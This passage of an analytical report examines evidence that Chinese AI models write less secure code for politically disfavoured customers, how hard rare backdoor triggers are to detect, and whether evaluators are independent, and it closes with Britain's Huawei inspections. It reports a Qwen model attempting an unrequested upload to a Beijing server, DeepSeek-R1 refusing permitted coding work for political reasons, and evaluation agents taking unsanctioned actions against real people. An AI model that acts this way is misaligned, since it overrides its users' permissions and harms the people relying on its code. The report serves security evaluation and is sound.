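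| | CrowdStrike | Booz Allen | Luria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller version | Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro | Qwen3-Coder |
| Western models | Two, unnamed | Claude Opus 4.6 | None |
| Size | 50 coding tasks, 30,250 prompts per model | 8 coding tasks, over 2,800 trials | 1 coding task, 190 programs per named customer |
| Scoring | Another AI model graded the code | Several methods | Attacks on the running program |
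| Main effect | Vulnerable code rose from 19% to 27.2% | Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose 130% | Hackable programs 19% more likely |
| Commercial interest | Sells security software | Promotes its own AI testing | Sells altered models |

CrowdStrike added a phrase to each request that said who the code was for and was irrelevant to the task. It tried 121 combinations of organisations and places, with five attempts at each task. The 27.2% figure is for requests that mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. Each combination produced 250 answers, so 68 programs were vulnerable, about 20 more than with no phrase. If the answers were independent and the phrase made no difference, chance would produce a rise this large about 1.5% of the time, or about twice in 120 comparisons. CrowdStrike reports that several phrases had statistically significant effects, but doesn't mention correcting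 for the number it tried. The pattern is better evidence than any single figure, because the phrases that led to significantly worse code included Falun Gong, the Uyghurs and Tibet, all sensitive subjects for the Chinese Communist Party.

Politics clearly affected what DeepSeek-R1 would do. It refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after drafting a detailed plan, while Western models almost always complied. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights, so a filter on DeepSeek's service did not cause the refusals. CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests emergent misalignment as a possible explanation, in which training for one narrow purpose affects a model's behaviour in unrelated tasks.

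In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, the researcher who posts as gersonkroiz and a colleague tried four approaches to repeating the result and saw no noticeable difference between two of CrowdStrike's phrases and a control. This is weak evidence against CrowdStrike's result. With 100 answers per phrase, as in one of the approaches, a real rise from 19% to 27% would reach statistical significance less than a third of the time. The grader also marked about 85% of the programs as vulnerable with no phrase added, which left little room for a rise. The researchers warned that their lack of security expertise, and details missing from CrowdStrike's account, might explain the failure.

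Booz Allen found a much larger effect in Qwen3-Coder. When the prompt mentioned a US federal agency, the vulnerability scores of two other Chinese models rose by 5% and 20%, Kimi K2.5's did not change, and Claude's fell by 18%. A buyer can't tell from these score changes how many programs an attacker could break into. According to its technical appendix, Booz Allen did 3,389 runs but scored only 1,016 for vulnerabilities because of refusals. With five models, 27 prompt versions and two languages, that averages fewer than four programs per combination, though Booz Allen repeated key tests up to 15 times.

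Booz Allen also wrote pairs of requests from American agencies, such as requests for tools to detect Chinese or Russian state hackers. It says the Chinese models accepted the Russian version and refused the Chinese one in all cases, although no model's average refusal rate in its chart exceeds 80%. This is good evidence that the refusals are political, but it does not show that the flaws in the code are. Booz Allen acknowledges that it has no proof of intent and saw no model insert a backdoor, but it still recommends banning Chinese models from US government work and critical infrastructure.

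Hirundo's scoring was the most realistic. It used *BaxBench* (2025), a public benchmark that runs each finished program and attacks it, so the result doesn't depend on another model's rating of the code. The choice of method made a large difference in Hirundo's tests: a code scanner flagged only two of 1,840 programs, while attacks succeeded against 1,144, according to SecurityLab's *Скрытый коммунизм в строках кода или обычная криворукость?* (2026).

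Luria's headline figure of 19% is a relative increase. Attackers could break into 70% of the programs for a US defence contractor and 59% of those for a Chinese one, a gap of 11 percentage points. If the customer made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large between 2% and 3% of the time. Nearly 47% of the programs for a Hong Kong democracy group let any user read everyone's secrets, compared with about 37% for neutral customers. But Hirundo tested only one task. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) notes that the company chose it because it had shown the clearest gap among 11 tasks in a small trial, so the average effect across different kinds of work is probably smaller.

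Adding a security instruction did not remove the gap. With the instruction, 74% of programs written for the US contractor were hackable, compared with 59% of those for neutral customers, though Hirundo built only 70 programs per prompt for this comparison. The instruction's failure is also limited evidence of deliberately hidden behaviour, because such instructions may do little in general. In the analysis that SecurityBrief UK reported, a simple request to follow good security practice improved results by only 1 to 8 percentage points.

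Hirundo then retrained the model to remove its pro-Party alignment, reportedly without using coding tasks. The programs it wrote for the US and Chinese contractors were then about equally hackable, at 56% and 55%. Luria calls this proof that the vulnerability lies in the model's weights, but that was already fairly clear, because Hirundo ran the weights itself and changed only the prompt. The result is more useful as evidence about the cause. If political retraining removed the gap, the gap probably came from the same source as the model's political slant, which makes a separate backdoor less likely but doesn't rule it out, because retraining can also disturb unrelated behaviour. In another comparison, the retrained model still wrote significantly weaker code for the US contractor than for a neutral customer.

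Luria compares the model to a "sleeper agent", the term AI safety researchers use for a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears, but the study's appendix says the study can't determine whether anyone put the gap there on purpose. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* found no outside replication by 1 November, although SecurityLab had reported that an independent check cast doubt on the conclusions.

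### The missing mirror-image test

None of the three studies shows whether American models do the same thing in reverse. Hirundo tested no American model. CrowdStrike reported vulnerability rates for its two Western models only for prompts without the added phrases. Booz Allen tested all five models with a prompt about a Chinese government agency, but its chart of changes in code quality covers only the American agency. To find out, testers could ask an American model to write the same program for an American contractor, a Chinese contractor and a football club, and then count the flaws in each version.

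Claude's 18% improvement shows that its code, too, varied by customer. If Claude also wrote safer code for the Chinese agency, the mention of a government would explain the change. If it improved only for the American agency, a reader in Beijing could fairly complain that an American model writes safer code for the US government than for others. Comparing results for the two agencies would also help explain Qwen3-Coder's result, since that model might write worse code for any government.

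### The arithmetic of rare triggers

The testers in these studies could guess which subjects might affect the code, because Beijing's political sensitivities are well known. A deliberate backdoor, however, could respond to almost anything, so an evaluator may have to test broadly and hope to come across the trigger.

Suppose an evaluator runs 3,000 randomly chosen prompts and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model fails on fewer than about 1 in 1,000 such prompts.

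Testing a model on 3,000 prompts provides useful evidence about common failures but little about rare ones. If a backdoor's trigger appears in one prompt in a million, the model would pass the evaluation about 99.7% of the time, or (1 − 0.000001)^3000. The evaluator would need about three million prompts for a 95% chance of meeting the trigger at least once. A publicly available service that handled ten million prompts a day would meet it about ten times a day.

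These figures assume that the test prompts resemble the ones people send and that the evaluator would recognise a failure. Qwen3-Coder wrote hackable programs for the Chinese contractor 59% of the time, so a single hackable program for an American one would not show that the model treats the two differently. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 59% to 70%, a tester would need about 290 programs for each customer. Checking 1,000 possible customers would take about 290,000 programs, and at the usual 5% threshold about 50 customers would appear to be treated differently by chance.

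### What detection research can and cannot do

Researchers who have a model's weights can also look for backdoors inside it. They can study its internal activity (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) for patterns that accompany bad behaviour, compare the model with an earlier version they trust, or retrain it and see what changes.

Methods for detecting backdoors work best in experiments where researchers create the backdoor themselves, because they know what to look for and can check whether they found it. A buyer of a foreign model usually has no example of the bad behaviour and no trusted earlier version for comparison. A detector that finds 95 of 100 backdoors in an experiment may find far fewer of those made by someone else, and nobody can measure how many it misses. Researchers can therefore sometimes show that a model has a backdoor, but they currently have no way to certify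 that a large model has none. Inspectors who searched Huawei's telecom equipment for backdoors faced the same difficulty.

This limit applies to models from every country, though the House committees' chairmen used it as an argument against Chinese ones. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes giving the same hidden behaviour to models from several developers, including IBM, OpenAI and Alibaba. The experimenter worked for none of these developers, so a buyer who downloads a model has to trust whoever supplied that copy as well as its developer.

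Closed models are even harder to check, because outsiders can't study their internal activity. A Chinese buyer would therefore be less likely to find a backdoor in a leading American model than an American buyer would be to find one in Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder.

### An upload that nobody requested

In October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere reported behaviour so rare that an ordinary evaluation would probably have missed it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026), Cohere had asked Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malware downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools, but then it listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs were installed, and tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud server in Beijing. The test environment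 blocked the upload. When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a normal detection rule.

Cohere saw this behaviour in fewer than one call in 100,000, so an evaluation with 3,000 calls would have at most a 3% chance of seeing it. The network monitoring that Hartford recommended for DeepSeek could easily show nothing unusual in thousands of calls to this model. Cornelißen (2026), in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, reported more than three million downloads of the model. At Cohere's upper limit, even one call per download would produce about 30 attempted uploads.

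Cohere said it couldn't tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training, but its co-founder Nick Frosst warned that Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting" (Constantin, 2026, *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*). He was generalising from a rare event in one model to a whole family. Cohere sells competing models, and its *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* presents the case as a reason for businesses to be wary of untrusted open-weight models.

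The security company Check Point then tested whether the model had a fixed destination for the upload. *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (Check Point, 2026) describes 64 replays, each of which stopped the recorded command just before the server's address and let the model finish it. The model produced 52 different addresses, some of them invalid (Wes, 2026, *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*). A backdoor built to send data to one particular server should have produced that server's address far more consistently.

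The replays began after the model had started the command, so they can't explain why it tried to upload anything. Wes concludes that the evidence supports the claim that the model acted unsafely but doesn't prove there was a backdoor, and advises companies not to give the model broad freedom to act until someone has investigated. Companies can follow that advice without deciding what Alibaba intended.

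### What would count as evidence of intent

A result that suits Beijing isn't enough to show intent. If a slant is as likely as a backdoor to produce an 11-point gap in code security, finding the gap doesn't change the odds between the two. A finding is evidence of intent only if a backdoor would produce it much more often than an accident or a slant would.

Very precise behaviour would suggest that a flaw was deliberate. If a model wrote sound code for every customer except one named power company, and always gave that company the same flaw, censored training data would be an unlikely cause. Qwen3-Coder's behaviour was far less precise, since most of the programs it wrote for the Chinese contractor were hackable too. The type of flaw also matters. Anyone with an account could exploit the flaw that Hirundo measured, whereas one that only someone with secret information could exploit would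 be much more suspicious.

Comparing models would also help. Booz Allen found no change in the code quality of Kimi K2.5, whose developer answers to the same government as Alibaba, so Chinese law does not by itself produce the effect. If models from several unrelated developers wrote slightly worse code for the same disfavoured groups, shared training data or content rules would be a simpler explanation than several secret operations. If the effect appeared suddenly in one version of one model, investigators could ask what the developer had changed. Hirundo did not separately test the effects of Qwen3-Coder's original training data and its later training to follow the developer's rules.

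Even a very specific hidden behaviour wouldn't show who was responsible, since a rogue employee or an outsider could have caused it. To establish that a government was involved, investigators would need evidence from the people who made the model, such as training examples written to produce the flaw, an official's order, or testimony from an engineer who carried it out.

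## Whether the evaluators are independent and publish evenly

No other evaluator has confirmed CAISI's findings on hijacking and political slant, so readers have to trust CAISI. How far they can do so depends partly on who can remove the agency's director or stop its reports, and the Trump administration did both in 2026. CAISI later resumed publishing, but every model it has publicly assessed since then is Chinese.

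### CAISI in 2026

In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes his removal partly to the administration's dislike of the company. Earlier in the year the administration had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company would not let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". If a director can lose the job over a former employer, American developers may also wonder whether CAISI will treat them equally.

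The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*) and was still doing both jobs in November.

In May the Commerce Department took details of CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI off its website without explanation. Two people familiar with CAISI told Transformer that it was still evaluating leading models much as before. But outsiders had lost an official record of which companies had agreed to testing.

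Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that administration officials told CAISI in June to pause its public reports while agencies carried out President Trump's executive order of 2 June. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. CAISI could still test models and share the results inside the government. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

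The centre became CAISSI after an order that Trump signed on 29 September, according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The new name matters less to its independence than a plan that emerged two weeks later. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the administration intended to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Under the plan, Cairncross, who had helped to halt the centre's reports, would supervise some of the people responsible for them.

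On 8 November, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News described a looser arrangement. Two former officials said that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that the White House might alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

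Most of this evidence comes from anonymous sources. It is about control over staff and publication, and none of the sources alleges that anyone changed a test result. That control is still a serious problem for outsiders, who see only what the government releases and can't check what it has left out.

### What CAISI published after June

The Associated Press wrote in November that the centre had "stopped publishing its research", but this is too sweeping. NIST's list of the centre's publications includes three model assessments from after the June instruction:

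| Model | Developer | Published |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai (China) | 17 July |
| Kimi K3, tested jointly with UK AISI | Moonshot AI (China) | 23 July |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai (China) | September |

By early December the centre had also issued guidance on preparing for incidents during training and testing, and a draft on measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model improves what people can do.

Either officials had lifted the instruction by mid-July, or it did not cover Chinese models. The instruction may have slightly delayed the GLM-5.2 assessment, which CAISI finished on 8 July and released nine days later. Z.ai released the model only after the halt began.

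The list contains no assessment of an American model from this period. American models appear in the three reports only for comparison, and the text of the Kimi K3 assessment refers to the best of them only as "the most cyber-capable U.S. models". This one-sidedness predates the June instruction, since all six assessments the agency has published since its 2025 reorganisation cover Chinese models. Before the reorganisation, the agency and its British counterpart published a joint evaluation of an American model that was not yet on sale.

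If each assessment had been equally likely to cover an American or a Chinese developer, the probability of six in a row covering Chinese developers would be 1 in 64. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be chance, but CAISI's mandate and its freedom to test open-weight models may explain part of it. American developers could also withdraw from their voluntary agreements if they disliked what CAISI published.

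### What a foreign reader can conclude from silence

Suppose 30% of American models have a serious weakness, and a Brazilian bank knows that CAISI has tested an American model and published nothing about it. If CAISI never publishes assessments of American models, the bank learns nothing from the lack of one, and the chance that the model has a serious weakness is still 30%.

If CAISI published selectively, an unpublished result would suggest a serious weakness. Suppose that 30 of every 100 American models it tested had a serious weakness, and that it released 80% of its good results and 20% of its bad ones. It would publish nothing about 24 models with a serious weakness and 14 without one, so an unpublished result would mean a 63% chance of a serious weakness. But CAISI has released no good results of this kind either, so it seems to be publishing nothing of this kind rather than favoring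 good results. The bank can't be sure of this, because it doesn't know how many American models CAISI has tested or what it found.

The reports on Chinese models help somewhat, because they give the bank American scores on the same tests, including tests of safeguards, and some of those scores are unflattering. But CAISI chooses which American models to include and designs each report around questions about the Chinese one, so a weakness found only in an American model might never come up.

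### The security reason

The government has a serious reason to withhold some results. According to Gizmodo, the June instruction followed growing concern that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Trump's June order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers.

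Attackers could learn from a detailed report which model suits their purpose and which of its safeguards fail. The developer of a closed model can fix a weakness privately before many people learn of it. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so its users need a warning straight away. This difference would justify publishing reports on Chinese open-weight models sooner than reports on American closed ones.

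However, it would not justify permanent silence about a flaw that an American developer had already fixed. It would also require prompt warnings about American open-weight models, which any attacker can download too. And some results seem safe to publish in summary, because they show how dangerous a model is without explaining how to carry out an attack. For example, UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of its hardest short hacking tasks and Mythos 68.6%, according to Digital Today. It also disclosed that GPT-5.5 completed the simulated company attack in two of ten attempts, and that no model broke into a simulated industrial control system.

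### Complaints from Congress

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 30 June asking them to let CAISI publish again "to the extent possible". The full letter is in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). Budd accepted the need for classified work by the NSA, but argued that open findings help other researchers and benchmark developers. He also valued CAISI's reports because they showed how Chinese models compared with American ones and helped businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms".

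A critic in China could quote that last reason as proof that Washington sees the reports as a competitive tool. If the administration had granted Budd's request in full, publication would still have become more even, because he asked for research on frontier models in general.

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained in a letter to Lutnick of 13 August that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration had told CAISI to study these subjects and publish evaluations "as appropriate". Khanna asked whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for them and how, without a permanent director, it would measure the risks from Chinese models. He also asked why the White House had "ousted"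 both Burns and Fall, although Bennet describes Fall's departure as a resignation.

Khanna writes of a "refusal to publish", but CAISI may have left the censorship test out of its recent work and so had no results to withhold. The omission is easy to understand in the Kimi K3 assessment, a quick study of cyber capabilities a week after the model's release. It is harder to explain in the GLM-5.2 assessment, a 21-page report on capabilities, safeguards and security.

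In Washington, Budd and Khanna say CAISI publishes too little, while critics abroad say its reports are biased. They could both be right, because an agency whose superiors decide what it may release can publish too little overall and still publish mostly about foreign companies. But the two groups want different remedies. More reports on Chinese censorship would satisfy Khanna but make the record more one-sided, whereas foreign critics would gain most from reports on American models.

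### The British institute

The Associated Press puts UK AISI's budget at about eight times CAISI's. Transformer puts it at almost six times, because it also counts a $10 million loan to CAISI spread over two years. Transformer estimates that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

The British institute is at least as close to political power as CAISI. It belongs to the Cabinet Office. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. A reader in Beijing could reasonably regard it as an arm of the British state. Like CAISI, it has no regulatory powers of its own.

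UK AISI publishes much more evenly than CAISI. It has published results on leading American models, on Chinese models, and on both together. Developers also publish some of its findings. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic released with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI.

AISI has also disclosed a failure of its own. During a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". An evaluator interested only in its reputation might have kept this quiet.

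This record is better evidence that UK AISI treats the United States and China fairly than that it is independent of Britain. Almost all the leading models come from those two countries, so the institute rarely has to decide whether to publish a bad result about a British company. The nearest case is Google DeepMind, which is based in London but belongs to an American company. Britain is also an American ally, but the institute has still published how well American models can attack a network.

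### Chinese evaluators and developers

China's main evaluators, CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory, depend on the state, and CAICT answers to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Foreign readers therefore have as much reason to ask who can block a Chinese report as Chinese readers have to ask who can block one from CAISI. However, the laboratory's 2025 risk analysis with Concordia AI covered a more balanced selection of models than CAISI's recent work.

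Chinese developers publish few safety results of their own. The American research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 (China Economic Review, *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, 2026, citing Reuters). It could match a published safety result to the specific model for 31 of them, or 3.6%. Only nine, or 1.1%, had such a result by the day of release, when buyers first had to decide whether to use the model. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models.

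These figures cover only published results, and companies may have tested models privately. They also count every release equally, so a company that published thorough results for its main model and none for nine smaller versions would score 10%, even if most customers used the main model. The count goes back to 2021, when developers anywhere published few safety tests. The reported figures don't include the same count for American companies, which a reader would need to judge whether nationality matters. Still, with only nine results by release day for 857 releases, a different way of counting is unlikely to make the record look good.

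Z.ai's two-week delay in releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 is a partial exception. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company said it needed time to test and strengthen its controls because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In its notes on *GLM-5.3*, the company wrote that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected".

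*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a Concordia AI researcher who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights. Z.ai's delay counts against the idea that Chinese developers release whatever they build regardless of risk, but it is weak evidence of independent evaluation. Z.ai chose both the length of the delay and the security partners that evaluated the model during it, and a warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking also advertises the model.

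Other Chinese developers have since become more cautious. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, describes a new DeepSeek policy with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. MiniMax reported that its M4 model could break some modern encryption schemes and chain flaws together to attack MiniMax's own infrastructure. The company left some capabilities out of the public version and plans to offer them separately to a few approved research institutions in China.

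This caution may reduce the risk of misuse, but it makes Chinese models harder to check from abroad. If the most dangerous capabilities are available only to Chinese institutions, an American or Japanese agency will have about as much trouble examining them as a Chinese laboratory has examining a closed American model.

### Signs of an independent evaluator

Foreign readers can't observe an evaluator's meetings with ministers, so they need signs of independence that are visible from outside. Legal separation from the government is one such sign, but it isn't enough to establish independence, and UK AISI has published fairly evenly without it.

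The director's terms of appointment are easy to check. A director who has a fixed term and can be removed only for misconduct has less to fear from an unwelcome finding than one who can be out of the job in four days. A bill in Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. Transformer expects this to give the agency some protection from political influence. The bill would protect the director only if it also limited the grounds for dismissal.

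CAISI's parent department matters too. Some members of Congress worry that the Commerce Department's duty to promote economic growth could conflict with CAISI's safety work, and have discussed moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, State or War. That might ease the commercial conflict, but Chinese readers would be unlikely to trust test results more if they came from the Department of War.

An evaluator gives stronger evidence of independence when it publishes against its national interest, for example by naming a domestic company and reporting a serious weakness in a product still on sale. One such report could be a gesture, so a steady record is more convincing. Readers can also compare how detailed the reports on domestic and foreign models are and how long they take to appear, because an evaluator could publish about both but give domestic companies an extra six months before publication.

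The best protection against selective publication is a rule that the evaluator announces before it sees any results. It could promise, for example, to publish a summary within 60 days of testing each model, and to list any report it withholds with the model's name, the date of the test and the reason. Readers could then count the withheld reports and see whose models they concerned, without learning the dangerous details.

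## Huawei: what years of government inspection settled

Britain spent a decade inspecting Huawei's telecom equipment at a laboratory that the company paid for and British intelligence supervised. The inspectors found hundreds of security flaws a year and blamed poor engineering, not the Chinese state. After two of their most critical reports, Britain gave Huawei a limited role in its 5G networks. Six months later it reversed that decision, citing American sanctions.

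### The laboratory in Banbury

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement between Huawei and the British government. It belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, but the government vetted its staff to the level required of intelligence officers. Three recruits failed the vetting in 2017 and had to leave. The centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018. GCHQ led the appointment of senior managers, and its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) directed the technical work.

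From 2014 an Oversight Board reported each year to the government's National Security Adviser on whether HCSEC was competent and independent. The head of the NCSC chaired the Board, a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair, and other members came from government departments, BT and Vodafone. Under the terms of reference, printed in the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018), members were to work by consensus, but GCHQ had the final say. The Board unanimously approved its reports from 2018 to 2021, so the Huawei executives on it also approved the criticism in them.

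The engineers in Banbury could examine Huawei's source code, test its equipment and build replicas of the operators' networks. They completed 39 product evaluations in 2018. When they found a flaw, they normally told the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. If a flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, they could delay giving Huawei the details so British operators could protect themselves first, as they did in 2019.

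The accountants Ernst & Young checked every year, at the government's expense, whether Huawei's headquarters could interfere with HCSEC's budget, hiring or reports. They found only small lapses. In 2019, for example, Huawei received three reports on low-impact flaws before the NCSC or the operators did. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* describes a potentially more serious problem, a contractual matter that had limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products HCSEC examined. The Board insisted that this freedom was vital.

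Huawei's money does not seem to have softened the findings. Who pays an evaluator may matter less than who picks its staff, chooses what it tests and decides what it publishes, and British officials controlled all three. That control could raise the suspicion that the officials wanted to find faults, but Huawei accepted the main criticisms, which makes this less likely.

### What the inspectors found

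The HCSEC Oversight Board advised in its *2016 Annual Report* that the risks from Huawei's equipment had been sufficiently mitigated. In 2018 it gave only "limited assurance" of this. Its *Annual Report 2019* describes "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security, and the NCSC repeated that judgment the following year.

The Board supported it with unusually specific evidence. HCSEC compared two versions of the software for a 4G base station, the equipment that connects phones to the network. The older version contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, from four releases, and 304 partial copies. With so many copies, engineers who repair a flaw in one can easily miss the others. The newer version had only six full copies but still seemed to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006.

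Inspectors also searched the software on one of the base station's public-facing circuit boards for functions that copy data in memory without checking whether it fits, a weakness attackers commonly exploit to get in. About 11% of calls to one family of copying functions used unsafe versions, which Huawei's own rules prohibited. In some source code, programmers had redefined the name of a safe function so that it ran an unsafe one. The NCSC thought that some developers might be "actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it".

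HCSEC reported several hundred flaws and other issues to British operators in 2018, and significantly more in 2019. The NCSC attributed the rise to better inspection and a few badly written components, and did not think Huawei's products had become worse. A count of flaws therefore depends partly on how hard the inspectors look. The Board's reports do not compare Huawei with Ericsson or Nokia. They show that Huawei fell short of good industry practice and its own rules, but not that its main competitors did better.

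Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years to improve its engineering. According to the 2021 report, Huawei had effectively repaired all the flaws HCSEC reported in 2020, but there had been "no overall improvement" in the quality of its products. One earlier repair had added a command that switched off some of a product's protective checks.

In both 2019 and 2020 the NCSC wrote that it did not believe the defects resulted from Chinese state interference. They were basic mistakes that many kinds of attacker could exploit. This judgment covers only the defects that HCSEC found, so it doesn't establish that the equipment had no hidden backdoor. Even if the flaws were accidental, an attacker who knew about some of them and could reach the equipment might have stopped parts of a network from working. China's intelligence services could have exploited them too.

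People on both sides of the dispute found support in the same findings. Caixin Global's *Huawei Risks Come from Poor Design, Not State Interference, U.K. Watchdog Finds* (2019) put the NCSC's judgment about Chinese state interference in its headline. The American law firm Skadden also mentioned that judgment in *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), but thought the report strengthened American officials' concerns. Mike Rogers, a former congressman who chaired a group opposed to Chinese 5G equipment, said Huawei was failing "cybersecurity 101", according to SC Media's *UK says Huawei coding quality still falls short* (2020). Each account was fair to part of the evidence, but the inspections supported complaints about careless programming much more than accusations of spying.

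### Matching the inspected code to the installed software

Programmers write software as source code, which people can read. Build tools then turn it into a binary, the file of machine instructions that the equipment runs. A binary is much harder to understand, so inspectors prefer to read the source code. But their findings apply to a working network only if its binaries were built from the code they read.

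HCSEC tried to establish this by a method called binary equivalence:

1. Huawei delivers the complete source code for a product, with the build tools and settings.
2. HCSEC uses them to build its own binary.
3. Engineers compare this binary with the one that Huawei releases to customers, and explain any differences.
4. They check that the operators' equipment runs the released binary.

Some differences are harmless, such as a date that the build tool inserts. If engineers can't explain a difference, they can't tell whether it comes from an untidy build process or from code that Huawei never showed them.

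HCSEC first tried this in 2011 and failed because Huawei had not delivered all the code. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* explains that a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the parts for features British operators had bought. Huawei seems to have delivered the full code only from 2017, so the inspectors had been working with incomplete code when the Board gave its favourable advice in 2016.

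Even with the full source code, HCSEC could not reliably build the same binary that Huawei released. Huawei's build computers often contained leftovers from earlier builds, and some of its tools could produce different results from the same source. Components with the same version number sometimes had significantly different contents. HCSEC had described many of these problems in 2016, but Huawei rejected the findings at the time. Later inspections confirmed that the problems existed throughout the company's products.

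By 2018 the engineers had created a repeatable build for one broadband product, but no British operator could install it because it depended on other software versions that their networks did not use. By the end of 2019 HCSEC had verified eight builds. Huawei promised to make matching possible for all official releases of network products sold in Britain from December 2020. The NCSC doubted that this would last, because each match was still a special project for Britain rather than a normal part of Huawei's software development.

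Matching also has to start again whenever the software changes. In 2019 Britain's four mobile operators used five versions of Huawei's 5G base station software, and HCSEC had to analyse each separately. Huawei said all five belonged to one global product line, but the NCSC had seen no evidence of this, so HCSEC could not rely on inspections in other countries.

A successful match shows only that the inspectors read the right code. As the Board pointed out, it does not show that the code is well written or secure. It also doesn't rule out sabotage in the build tools, because a rigged tool could add the same hidden instructions to HCSEC's binary and to Huawei's, and the two would still match.

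### What moved each decision

The American decision came long before most of this evidence. The House intelligence committee's 2012 report, which Rogers co-wrote, advised keeping Huawei and ZTE out of sensitive government systems and urged companies to find other suppliers. The committee based its advice on the companies' ties to the Chinese state and on answers it considered evasive, not on a test of their equipment. It doubted that testing could find every flaw a clever insider had planted. ZTE replied that the committee had focused too narrowly on "vendor locations not on equipment security", according to Converge Digest. ZTE also complained that the committee had left out Western vendors and their Chinese manufacturing partners, and proposed security checks for every supplier. ZTE was largely right about the committee's priorities, but checking every supplier would not have removed the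 fear of a planted flaw.

Britain treated ZTE differently from Huawei. In April 2018 the NCSC, which described ZTE as a Chinese state-owned enterprise, warned operators that it could not mitigate the national security risks of using ZTE equipment in British networks. The NCSC published no inspection of ZTE's products comparable to HCSEC's work, so its warning rested on the supplier and its place in British networks.

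On 28 January 2020 the British government decided to give high-risk vendors a limited role in 5G. They could supply up to 35% of the access network, which connects phones and other devices, but were barred from the core, which controls the network, and from sensitive locations and safety-critical networks. The NCSC's technical director said in the South China Morning Post's *British cybersecurity officials publicise distrust of Huawei* that the agency had always treated Huawei as a high-risk vendor. Its reasons, given in its January 2020 advice, included Huawei's poor engineering, Chinese intelligence law and the company's place on the American Entity List.

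Test results contributed to the January decision but did not determine it. The critical reports of 2018 and 2019 did not lead the government to ban Huawei, and an excellent report would not have let the company into the core. Inspection was still a condition of approval, because operators could use a high-risk vendor only if it had a risk-reduction plan that the NCSC had designed. Huawei was the only vendor with such a plan, and HCSEC was an essential part of it.

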